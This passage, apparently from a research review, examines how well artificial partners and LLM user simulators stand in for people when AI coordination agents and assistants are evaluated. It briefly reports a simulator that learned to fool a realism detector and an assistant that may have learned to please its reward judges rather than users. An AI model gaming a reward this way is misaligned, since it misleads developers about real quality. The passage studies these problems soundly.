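A paper that reports only proxy scores lacks this protection, and the danger grows as more teams use the same proxy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that there are over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. Even if every team tests its method only once, researchers will tend to develop the ideas that have done well with the standard clones and abandon the others.

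Dizdarević and colleagues tried to prevent this in Hanabi by keeping their proxies on a server. A team must register its experiment in advance and then receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The server sends the agent only what a player at the table could see, so the agent can't look at its own cards. These rules make it hard to tune an agent directly to the proxies. The field could still adapt to the leaderboard over many entries, but much more slowly than by tuning with unlimited games.

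### Building a better proxy for Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies by first cloning human players. They trained a recurrent network on their full set of 147,621 games to predict a player's next move from everything the player had seen and done so far in the game. After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score.

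They then trained the clones in self-play, using the KL penalty to keep them close to where they had started. Without the penalty, this training produced a weak player or one whose conventions no longer suited people. They made two proxies for each team size, with different network designs and penalty strengths. The table compares the proxies with the clones they came from and with the people in the released games. The ranges cover the two clones or proxies of each kind.

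| Players | Average score | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player clones | 19.0–19.6 | 11–18% |
| Two-player proxies | 22.6–23.0 | 0.04–0.10% |
| People, two players | 23.4 | None of 1,858 |
| Three-player clones | 5.2–7.3 | 66–76% |
| Three-player proxies | 20.9–21.2 | 0.2–0.3% |
| People, three players | 23.3 | None of 1,221 |

The extra training could have turned the clones into strong players that no longer resembled people, so the researchers made three checks. They first tested whether the proxies could still predict human moves in games that the clones had not trained on. In two-player games, which have 20 possible moves, a proxy's first choice matched the person's move 63 per cent of the time, and one of its first two choices matched 82 per cent of the time. In three-player games, which have 30 possible moves, its first choice matched 43 to 44 per cent of the time. The proxies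 were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the clones, so the extra training made them somewhat less like people.

With an accuracy of 63 per cent, the proxy's first choice would differ from a given player's move about 12 times in a two-player game, which lasts about 65 turns. Hanabi often offers several sensible moves, and two experts would not always choose the same one, so it is hard to say how much of the 37 per cent is error without knowing how often one expert predicts another's move.

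Another check compared the proxies' playing style with people's on two statistics. The first is how much a player knows about a card when playing it, with colour and rank counting half each. In two-player games, people averaged 0.44 and the proxies 0.43 and 0.44. The second is the share of turns with a hint token available on which the player gives a hint. This was 0.47 for people and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies. In three-player games, the proxies' figures were also within 0.03 of people's.

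These matches show that the proxies rely on implied meanings about as much as people do, since a player who waited to know a card's colour and rank before playing it would average 1.0. They do not show that the proxies give hints the same meanings as people do. Two groups could hint equally often and play cards with equally little information, even if one took a certain hint to mean "play your newest card" and the other took it to mean "play your oldest". Prediction accuracy is better evidence of shared meanings, because a proxy with the wrong convention would often predict the wrong card.

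For the last check, the researchers paired the proxies with the clones. The pairs tended either to coordinate very well or to fail completely, and the median scores were high, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions. This check is partly circular because the proxies started as clones and lost reward for departing from them, so the two were likely to have something in common. It also uses clones to represent people, although the researchers built the proxies because the clones represented people badly.

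### Whether the repaired proxy is still human

A proxy can be more reliable than the clone it came from without being less human, because people are also more reliable than the clones. None of the released human games scored below 13. If people had scored zero as often as the two-player clones did, the released two-player games would include at least 200 zeros. Provided that the researchers drew the games at random and did not leave out lost ones, the clones' failures do not reflect how people play. The same data show, with 95 per cent confidence, that people lose fewer than about 0.16 per cent of two-player games, and both two-player proxies also lose less often than that. The three-player proxies still score about two points less than people on average, so they are hardly too strong to represent them.

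This comparison covers people playing with people and proxies playing with proxies. A test instead pairs the proxy with an unfamiliar agent, often one that breaks the usual conventions. The recordings don't show how people respond to such an agent, because all the recorded players followed the conventions of the same website. Self-play training added new situations, but the proxy's partner was always another copy of itself. When an agent gives a hint that no player on the site would give, the proxy's response depends on how its network generalises.

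Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the proxies are not static. Their networks retain the history of the game, including the partner's moves, so after a surprising move a proxy can adjust to a partner who follows another convention. They add that the website's conventions are a large collection of techniques, which players mix according to their skill, so the recordings contain some variety. Both points are fair, and the memory and variety make these proxies better than the Overcooked clones, which respond only to the current state of the kitchen. But the networks still had to learn how to respond to surprising moves, and their training data contained few examples of partners from outside the community.

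People sometimes give up on a confusing partner, as some of Siu and colleagues' participants did with the Other-Play agent. Others might become more cautious after losing a life, playing only cards they are certain of. A proxy doesn't lose patience, so testing with one may overestimate how well a confusing agent would do with people. It may also underestimate this, because a person who notices a strange but consistent habit can work it out and start to use it.

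Dizdarević and colleagues call play with people the ultimate validation of their proxies, but leave it to future work. They propose to compare people's scores and experiences when playing with proxies and with other people, which would show whether the proxies are convincing team-mates. To find out whether the proxies are also a good test of other agents, researchers would have to pair people with the agents on the leaderboard and check whether those agents rank in the same order as they do with the proxies.

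### The same winner in both tests

Some evidence comes from five studies using Overcooked and similar games, in which researchers tested the same kinds of agent with artificial test partners and with people.

| Study | People | Artificial test partner | Best agent in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Clone of people | Trained with a clone |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Clone of people | Fictitious Co-Play |
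| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | Clone of people | State-Blocked Coordination |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | Clone of people | Cross-Environment Co-Play |
| *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* | 66 | Agents with preferences of their own | Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP) |

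The same agent won with both proxies and people every time. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the winner was always the method that the study set out to support. A team whose new method wins with proxies but loses with people has less reason to publish. If the team also tuned its own method more carefully than the others, that method will have an advantage with any partner, human or artificial.

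The state-blocking study shows how this can happen. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination, trains extra partners that lose reward for coming near a "blocked" state. A cook that has to avoid one corner of the kitchen finds another way to the pot, and so acquires a different habit while still trying to deliver soup. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would only produce an incompetent partner. The training program therefore chooses a state s to block with probability proportional to

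exp(−β · ΔV(s)),

where ΔV(s) is the amount by which blocking s lowers the expected score. The weight β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the program blocks states almost at random at first and later avoids the essential ones. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself.

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. State-Blocked Coordination came first in every kitchen, with both people and proxies. But the researchers chose its penalty size and number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, while E3T, a noisy self-play method from Yan and colleagues, used 30 per cent random moves in all five. Yan and colleagues had found that E3T did best with no random moves in the Forced Coordination kitchen. A poor setting would hurt E3T with both people and proxies, so the two tests would agree without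 either confirming the other.

### The order of the rest

A better check is whether the whole order of methods is the same. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ],

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two tests. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

No single study in the table compares enough methods to validate a proxy unless the agreement is almost perfect. With six methods, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the two orders can differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbours, such as second with third and fifth with sixth. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders come that close to a given order, so the probability of matching either it or its reverse this closely by chance is 3.3 per cent. A third swap lowers ρ to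 0.83 and raises the probability to 5.8 per cent. With three methods, even identical orders happen by chance one time in six.

The state-blocking study reports average deliveries with people for six of its methods. The next table compares these with the same agents' cross-play scores, averaged here over the five kitchens. For four of the methods, it also includes the scores Yan and colleagues reported with clones of people.

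| Method | Deliveries per game with people | Cross-play score | Score with clones (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 2.9 | 279 | – |
| E3T | 2.6 | 126 | 114.1 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 2.1 | 108 | 89.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 | 224 | 71.7 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 | 153 | – |
| Self-play | 1.2 | 154 | 65.8 |

Cross-play scores predicted the results with people poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.03 between the first two columns. Part of the reason is the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where self-play agents score very high with one another because each can work almost alone. Leaving that kitchen out of the cross-play average raises the correlation to 0.46, which is still far from significant. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T account for much of the disagreement. Separately trained Fictitious Co-Play agents worked well with one another and E3T agents did not,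 but people delivered nearly twice as many soups with E3T as with Fictitious Co-Play.

Tests with Yan and colleagues' clones did much better. They ranked the four methods in the same order as the test with 40 people did three years later, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Earlier tests with people by Yan, Jha, Liang and their colleagues each support part of this order.

The comparison combines studies that trained their own versions of each method, and versions can differ a lot. Fictitious Co-Play did better than a clone-trained agent when paired with Strouse and colleagues' participants, but worse than one when paired with Liang and colleagues'. Even so, the pattern suggests that a clone of people, though imperfect, is a better guide to how an agent will perform with people than separately trained copies of the same agent.

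Proxies predict the order of methods more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. The clone-trained agent's lead in Carroll and colleagues' study shrank when people replaced the proxy. In contrast, E3T's lead over Fictitious Co-Play was 59 per cent with Yan and colleagues' clones and 86 per cent with people in the state-blocking study. An agent that does 30 per cent better than another with a proxy may therefore not have the same lead with people.

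### Test partners chosen for variety

Where no recordings exist, a researcher can test agents with artificial partners. Choosing these partners is difficult, since partners that behave alike repeat the same test. *ZSC-Eval* offers a procedure for choosing them, which *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* follows.

The procedure starts with a pool of candidates that have preferences, like the training partners used by Yu, Gao and colleagues. The study's burrito-making game has nine preferences in three groups of three. Each candidate has the three preferences from one group, and each preference can be a like or a dislike, which gives eight candidates per group and 24 in all. Each candidate trains with a second agent that learns the best response to it.

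The next step is to compare the best responses rather than the candidates themselves. Two candidates may look different and still need the same help from a partner, in which case the second adds little to the test. The researchers count how often each best response performs each kind of event, scale the counts, and write them as a vector φ. They then choose the set S of 12 candidates that maximises

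log det K_S, where K_S contains the product φᵢ · φⱼ for every pair in S.

The determinant is the square of the volume the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. This ranges from 0, when two partners need the same response and θ is 0, to 1, when the responses they need have nothing in common. Maximising the determinant therefore favours partners that need different kinds of help.

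A varied set of test partners may not represent the people who will use the agent. Suppose nine people in ten are ordinary cooks and one in ten refuses to touch plates. Agent A delivers ten soups with an ordinary cook and two with a cook who refuses plates, while agent B delivers eight with either. Over the whole population, A averages 9.2 soups and B averages 8. In a test with one partner of each kind, A averages 6 and B averages 8, so a designer relying on the test would choose B even though A is better for the average user. The test may still suit a designer who wants to avoid serving anyone badly. But the designer also chose which preferences to include, without human data to show whether anyone who refuses plates will ever use the agent.

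Dizdarević and colleagues describe ADVERSITY, a related approach in Hanabi that trains skilled partners to follow deliberately different conventions. It avoids partners that fail through incompetence, but it also does not establish how many people use each convention.

### What people notice and test partners miss

The burrito study then tested its agents with people. Each cook sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares around itself, so its partner is often out of sight. The study's agent, PIP, has extra networks that estimate where the hidden partner is and what it will do next. The two agents it was compared with, GAMMA and GOAT, also train with generated partners but lack these networks. GOAT adds an adversary that searches for generated partners the agent plays badly with. Each of the 66 participants played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which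 was which.

| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Chosen as best partner | Overall rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 72 | 356 | 10 people | 3.45 |
| GOAT | 81 | 370 | 8 people | 3.18 |
| PIP | 120 | 476 | 48 people | 5.27 |

The agents ranked in the same order with artificial partners and with people, but PIP's lead over GAMMA fell from 65 per cent with artificial partners to 34 per cent with people. The scores with artificial partners are averages over four kitchens, calculated here from the published results. The researchers report significant advantages for PIP over both rivals in score, preference and every survey category.

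People scored slightly more with GOAT than with GAMMA but rated GAMMA higher in all six survey categories, including predictability and adaptability. The difference in score is well within the margin of error, and the study did not test whether the two agents' ratings differ significantly. If the preference is real, someone who tested only for score would choose the agent people like less.

A program can count some causes of complaints, such as collisions. In the state-blocking study, people rated their teamwork with the agent from 1 to 7, and the agent with the highest ratings also had the fewest collisions per delivery. A researcher could count an agent's collisions with a proxy as an early warning that people will find the agent annoying. This would work only if the proxy moved around the kitchen as people do, unlike a clone that acts at random whenever it has stood still for three steps.

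### The limits of tests with people

Human studies are an imperfect standard too. Most sessions are very short, so much of what they measure is how a beginner copes with an unfamiliar partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents in one kitchen. At five steps a second, that is four minutes of scored play in an experiment that took a median of 34 minutes. In the burrito study, people followed a tutorial of 18 guided steps, practised freely for a minute, and then played with each agent for two minutes.

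People who work with an agent every day will learn its habits, and may come to like a rigid but predictable partner they disliked at first. Experts in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi study averaged about three points more with piKL3 in the second experiment, which allowed repeated games, than in the first. Practice may explain part of the rise, although the later players also knew which agent they had and earned money for each point. Tests using a proxy with fixed habits can't measure this learning, and two-minute games with real people miss most of it.

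Few human studies cover many situations. The state-blocking study tested all five kitchens, but several others tested only two. The samples are also narrow. Participants are often paid workers from recruitment websites, whose reasons for playing differ from those of someone who has bought a robot. A flat payment gives them little reason to care about the score.

Small samples are the hardest limitation to overcome. In the burrito study, the average scores with GAMMA and GOAT differ by 15 points. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 27 points. A study would need about 1,700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference that size. Good players probably score well with both agents, which makes the comparison more precise, but a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores would only halve the number of people needed.

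With enough games, a proxy can estimate the difference between two agents' scores to within a point, but that estimate may be wrong for real people. Which test to use depends on which has the larger error. With n people, the typical error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's scores with the two agents. With a proxy and unlimited games, the only error left is the proxy's bias, the quantity at the start of this section. For GAMMA and GOAT, a proxy that misjudged the difference by less than 27 points would be more accurate than the test with 66 people was. PIP led by more than 100 points, so the test with people was accurate enough, and they could also say why they preferred it.

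## Language models as substitutes for human users

Unlike cooking agents, assistants built on language models have to understand sentences, and many also use tools, such as a shop's order database, on a user's behalf. Their developers face the same shortage of human partners. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 for each conversation with a writing assistant, which lasted 28 minutes on average. At that rate, a hundred thousand practice conversations would cost a million dollars. Developers therefore train and test assistants with user simulators, which are usually ordinary language models instructed to play a person who wants something.

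Such a simulator still depends on human data, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it played Hanabi, because its language model was trained on an enormous amount of human text. But as with artificial cooks, the developer needs no recordings of people doing the task. As of September 2025, few studies had directly compared the behavior of simulated and real users, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), but several appeared in 2026.

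### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Language models usually learn from ratings of single replies, which favours answers that look complete over clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying whether to keep common words such as "the". Finished code looks more helpful than a question, but if it handles those words the wrong way, the user has to correct it later. CollabLLM, a method from Wu and colleagues, instead rates a reply by how the conversation turns out.

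The assistant first writes a candidate reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then plays the user. It knows the user's goal, sees the conversation so far and has instructions to keep to the user's style. The two programs continue for a few turns, and the training program scores the whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement.

The task score compares the result with a reference, such as the known answer to a maths problem. Length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and λ sets the penalty for it. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A conversation can continue in many ways, so the reward for a reply is the average of R over sampled continuations. Training then makes replies with higher averages more probable. Looking more turns ahead generally gave better results, and the researchers recommend two turns as a compromise between quality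 and computation.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this way. In conversations with the simulator, its task scores in writing, coding and maths were on average 18.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of the same model instructed to ask questions. In maths, for example, its accuracy was 16.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the instructed model.

The researchers then had 201 people on Mechanical Turk write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. Training with a role-played user can therefore produce an assistant that real people like better, at least for writing.

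One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. The simulator may have encouraged this. If it answers every question patiently, training understates how much of a burden questions are for a person. In another test, the researchers gave an assistant trained on coding a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training, but it also failed to answer 28 per cent of the clear ones directly, up from 10 per cent.

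### An assistant that guesses the goal

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained a language model to infer a person's goal from their actions, so that a helper in a simulated home can fetch what the person needs. They used no labels for what anyone was thinking. Their household training data also contained no recordings of people, because a planning program played the person.

As it watches, the model lists several possible goals m and gives each a probability q(m). Its reward is

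Σ q(m) [ log P(actions | m) + log P(m) ] − Σ q(m) log q(m).

The first sum is high when the goals the model considers likely explain the actions and are plausible in themselves. The last term, the entropy of the model's guesses, rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals. Without this term, the helper's speedup in simulation fell from 19.1 to 5.2 per cent. In the household tasks, a larger language model estimates both P's. It would give a low P(m) to putting an apple in the dishwasher, for example, so the knowledge of human habits comes from what that larger model learned from text.

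Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then did four household tasks in a simulated apartment, alone or with a helper. The helper used the base model (Qwen3-4B), the same model after MindZero training, or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Speedup is the number of steps people needed alone divided by the number they needed with help, minus one.

| Task | Steps alone | Speedup, base model | Speedup, MindZero | Speedup, Gemini 3 Flash |
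|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 23.7% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| B | 47 | −18.5% | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| C | 47 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| D | 114 | −3.9% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Average | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The base model slowed people down on two tasks. On task B, they needed 47 steps alone and 58 with its help. Zhang and colleagues warn that a helper that commits early to a wrong goal can waste a lot of time, and this may have happened here. After training, the model helped on all four tasks.

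A study of 12 people cannot show much more than that. If each did every task once, they played 48 games across 16 combinations of task and condition. Each entry in the table then comes from about three games, and one confused player could have produced a slowdown. The standard error reported for MindZero's average, 6.3 points, matches the spread over the four tasks rather than over the 12 people. With four values, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the speedup runs from about −0.5 to 40 per cent, so the data do not quite rule out that the helper made no difference.

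The improvement over the base model is better supported, at 17 points with an interval of about 3 to 31. The comparison with Gemini is inconclusive because the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points in MindZero's favour to 19 in Gemini's, so the test does not show that the small model is as good as the large one. MindZero's average speedup with people was close to the 19.1 per cent it achieved with the planning program. This is encouraging, but the interval is so wide that the match could easily be luck.

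### A customer played by a program

The best-known use of a simulated user in testing is τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each task gives the simulator a customer's situation and wishes, such as returning one item and changing another order. The agent does not see this description. It has to talk to the customer, look up and change records in a database, and follow the company's policies. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies gave the customer any required information. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

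The agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers used different simulators, a reader could mistake a nine-point gap caused by the simulators for a difference between their agents.

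In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator with 451 people, who together covered all 165 tasks three times. They also tested 31 simulators with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

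The conversations suggest why. Of people's messages, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 per cent and 49 per cent when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulators also tend to give all their details at once, such as a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person may give only a first name and wait to be asked for more. When something goes wrong, people may blame the agent, while simulators more often politely try another approach. The researchers counted these habits by matching words and patterns, so the counts do not show how often a reaction followed an actual mistake by the agent.

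People also make more mistakes than simulated users do. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone in 62 per cent of the human conversations and 40 per cent of the simulated ones, and the agent alone in 24 per cent of the human conversations and 49 per cent of the simulated ones. A developer who studies only simulated failures will work on how the agent carries out requests and may miss how badly it copes with a confused customer.

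Even a perfect simulator would not settle how to judge whether an agent has succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, they said it had in 71 per cent of the cases the benchmark marked as failures. They also rated a third of the benchmark's passes as failures or only partial successes. Participants could not see the database and may have overlooked wrong entries in it, so their judgments are not definitive either. But GPT-5.1 was a poor substitute for their opinions. It rated the agent as much more human-like than they did and expressed more willingness to use it again.

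In both studies, people played customers from written instructions and had no money or parcel at stake. Real customers might be less patient than these participants, which would widen the gap.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of users. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tasks. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, which makes the simulated average 50 per cent by design. The table shows results for people aged 18 to 34. Its last column is the average distance between the human and simulated success rates across the levels of difficulty.

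| Group | Agent's success with people | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average is therefore almost exactly right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

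The difference between dialects was significant (p < .001) after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

A simulator can also match the average success rate while being wrong about individual tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts at tasks that it had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39.0 per cent of attempts at tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to score them. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This chance effect doesn't alter the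 comparison between groups of participants, because they all drew on the same 18 tasks.

### Fitting simulators to real conversations

Defenders of simulators reply that developers have been using the wrong models. Companies train assistants to be clear, thorough and helpful, but users often are not. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. They instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation.

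Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this approach in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by the same method and changed only the simulator, so their comparison isolates the effect of the training partner, unlike those in most Overcooked studies. All the simulators used the same underlying model. Some were instructed to play a user, while one was trained on users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

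The first two columns of the table show how language-model judges scored the assistants, out of 100, in conversations with a role-played user and with a fitted user that none of the assistants had trained with. The third shows wins over the untrained assistant on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. The fourth comes from 283 people, who saw two assistants' replies side by side while writing a document and chose the better one at each turn.

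| Simulator used in training | Score with role-played user | Score with new fitted user | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Role-played | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played, real opening messages | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-played, random personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% | – |
| Fitted to real users | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

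People preferred the assistant trained with the fitted user to the untrained one (95 per cent interval 54.3 to 61.8 per cent). They also preferred it to the assistant trained with the role-played user in 57.3 per cent of comparisons, and they liked the role-play-trained assistant no better than the untrained one. On WildBench, it beat the role-play-trained assistant by most in creative writing. Its lead was not significant in maths and coding, where there is often a right answer and the user's reactions matter less.

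This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also trained with a role-played user but did please people. Suh and colleagues followed that study's writing test, but they used a different assistant, simulator and reward, so role-playing may work in some set-ups and fail in others. Using a larger model to play the user did not reliably help, but increasing the fitted simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench win rate from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent.

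However, fitted simulators have trouble keeping to a task. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator matches people. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, the best role-playing model 76.0 and UserLM 62.0. UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' poor understanding of their instructions rather than to realism.

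Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded their simulator for conveying every part of its task and for fooling a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When the detector was not retrained, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. In the final test, 46.2 per cent of the new simulator's conversations stayed on task and passed as natural, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. More than half still failed, even though a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors to pass as natural.

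Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model judge whether a message could have come from the real user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* reports better results, including in human evaluation. Gul and colleagues found such judges unreliable as a reward for natural behaviour, so researchers still disagree about the best way to measure realism.

To be useful for training, a realistic simulator must also produce better agents. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations, some of which included users' notes on what they were thinking. They also trained it to imitate 13 awkward habits, such as changing requirements midway and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulators. This suggests that the agents had not merely learned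 one simulator's quirks, but it is not direct evidence of how well they would work with people.

Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of τ-bench conversations when recent leading models play the customer, but in 63.6 per cent when people do. With purpose-built simulators, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 per cent with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, part of the gap is due to the newer agent rather than to easier customers.

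### Giving the simulator a persona

A developer without suitable recordings can give a role-playing model different personas, much as others train cooking agents with varied partners. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with small chat assistants, random personas, such as an impatient user, raised the WildBench win rate from 55.4 to 61.3 per cent. Real opening messages did nearly as well, at 59.9 per cent. Training on real users' messages gave a higher rate, 68.4 per cent, with the same underlying model.

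Personas can also make a simulator a better judge of assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulators with people using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When simulators were given profiles of a user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, this correlation means that simulators and people put about three in four pairs in the same order.

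Realistic personas are hard to write. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write one for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with human users. Seshadri and colleagues instructed their simulator to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups it had matched worst. Both teams needed data from people to find out whether the change had worked.

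### Screening before a test with people

The most modest defence of simulators is that they only need to narrow down the set of candidate agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. As with cloned test proxies, a simulator that inflates every agent's score equally does not change the ranking. The main τ-bench experiments with people each used a single agent, so they cannot show whether rankings stay the same when people replace simulators.

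In Suh and colleagues' study, the role-played user gave almost the same score, 88.5 and 88.7, to two assistants that people could tell apart. The new fitted user put all the assistants in the same order as WildBench and ranked people's favourite first. Its agreement with WildBench is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on WildChat users, but the 283 people whose favourite it matched came from elsewhere.

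With both simulators, the assistant trained with a role-played user also scored higher than the untrained one, by 20 and 12 points, although people had no preference between the two assistants. The scores came from the same judges that supplied the reward in training, so the trained assistant may have learned to please the judges rather than the users. If this assistant had been the only candidate, a developer relying on either simulator would have released it as a clear improvement.
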